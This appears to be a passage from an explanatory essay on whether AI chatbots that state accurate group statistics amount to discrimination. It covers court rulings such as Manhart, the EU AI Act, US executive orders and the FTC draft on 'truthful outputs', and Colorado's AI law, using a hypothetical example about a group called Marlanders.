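The disagreement matters little for the manager, because both sides can condemn her for rejecting the applicant. It matters more for a reader who privately accepts a chatbot's description of her Marlander neighbour but treats him no differently. Basu could say that she has wronged him, but Enoch and Spectre could not. No experiment can settle who is right, but "discrimination" usually refers to how people are treated, so a private belief alone would not usually count.

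### How courts treat true averages

Treating people differently because of an accurate group statistic can still be illegal discrimination. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power once required women to pay about 15% more than men into its pension fund, because women live longer on average and so collect more. In *Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court accepted that the generalisation was true but held that the policy was illegal sex discrimination, because the law protects individuals and many women don't live as long as the average man.

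The European Court of Justice reached a similar result in *Test-Achats* (2011). European Union law had let countries permit insurers to charge men and women different premiums if accurate statistics justified the difference. The court struck down that exemption because it conflicted with equal treatment.

Neither ruling stops anyone from publishing life expectancy figures. Speech alone can sometimes break the law. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company had said publicly that it would not hire immigrants because customers didn't want them in their homes. The European court held that this was direct discrimination even without an identified victim, since such a statement would deter people from applying. It didn't matter whether he was right about his customers. He was announcing how his company would treat applicants, which a chatbot does not do when it describes a group.

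The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats accuracy and fairness as compatible. Companies that make high-risk systems, including those that rank job applicants, must check their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and ensure the systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone might ask it about Marlanders. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them for uses such as hiring until as late as December 2027.

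### The American dispute over "truthful outputs"

The US government has adopted the case for accuracy as policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order on AI systems that federal agencies buy. It warns that ideological biases or social agendas in models can make their output less accurate. According to the White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

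The order's examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of America's Founding Fathers. This is a clear error because we know what they looked like. A model should also count as failing at truth-seeking if it exaggerates how few managers are women or treats a weak statistic as knowledge about an individual.

In December 2025, a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), warned that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination might force models to "produce false results" so that protected groups don't fare differently. Trump also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, to issue a policy on state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

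The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output away from what they reasonably expect, even to comply with state law. The company might avoid deceiving them by making clear that it puts other objectives first. The FTC asked for public comments on the draft in July and doesn't appear to have adopted a final version since comments closed on the 31st.

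The draft drew several objections. Noble and Tsukayama argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026) that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a comment also signed by eight other organisations, urges the FTC to withdraw the draft. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a commentary by the law firm ZwillGen, argues that the FTC misunderstands what "accurate" means for an AI system.

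Accuracy and equal treatment do sometimes conflict. In the bookkeeping example, a program that scores applicants by their chance of being skilled would give Marlanders slightly lower scores on average. If a law required equal average scores, the company would have to make the predictions a little less accurate. But *Manhart* shows that a law can forbid an employer to act on a true average without making anyone state a false one. The conflict is therefore most serious when the model's output is itself the decision, such as a score with a fixed cut-off, and much weaker for text that people read.

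### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's original 2024 law required developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, according to a later Colorado General Assembly bill that reproduces its wording. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case two weeks later, alleging that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

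The Colorado General Assembly then replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Companies must tell people that they use it. If someone gets an unfavourable decision, the company has 30 days to explain what part the technology played. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision.

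None of these duties requires a model to give a false answer, but discrimination can still be costly for companies. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the new law voids contract clauses that would protect a party from paying for its own discriminatory use of the technology.

The new law would probably not cover the chatbot in the Marlander case. The law excludes systems that answer questions in ordinary language if no one markets or intends them for such decisions and their usage policy prohibits using them that way. The manager would still have to obey ordinary employment law.

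Colorado's attorney general has also agreed not to enforce either the old law or the new one until the rules are complete and the court has ruled on a request to block enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado narrows its AI law as the FTC signals a new federal approach*. The attorney general's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes draft rules filed in August 2026, with a hearing scheduled for 26 October.

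### Statistics, typical cases and individuals

A chatbot could report a fact about Marlanders this way: "According to last year's labour survey, 60% of working Marlanders had farm jobs." This wording gives readers a source they can check and shows that 40% did other work. Repeating the statistic is not discrimination in any ordinary sense, although a reader could use it to discriminate. If the survey is sound, a chatbot that refuses to report it withholds useful information from readers, including Marlanders.

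"The typical Marlander is a cheerful fruit picker with little schooling" is harder to defend, even if each part is true of most Marlanders. Suppose 60% pick fruit, 60% are cheerful and 60% have little schooling. If these traits are unrelated, 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, of Marlanders have all three. The full description is then wrong about nearly four in five Marlanders, even though each trait fits the majority. Someone who needs an example for a story or lesson would do better to ask for several different people, along with the actual figures.

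"This applicant is a Marlander, so he is probably unsuited to bookkeeping" is a judgment about one person based on his group's average. If the manager rejects him for that reason, she discriminates against him, however good the survey was. She would have learned far more from his test result. It can be legitimate to use group averages in decisions about individuals. For example, a doctor may offer a patient a test for a disease because it is common in his group, and then rely on the patient's own result.
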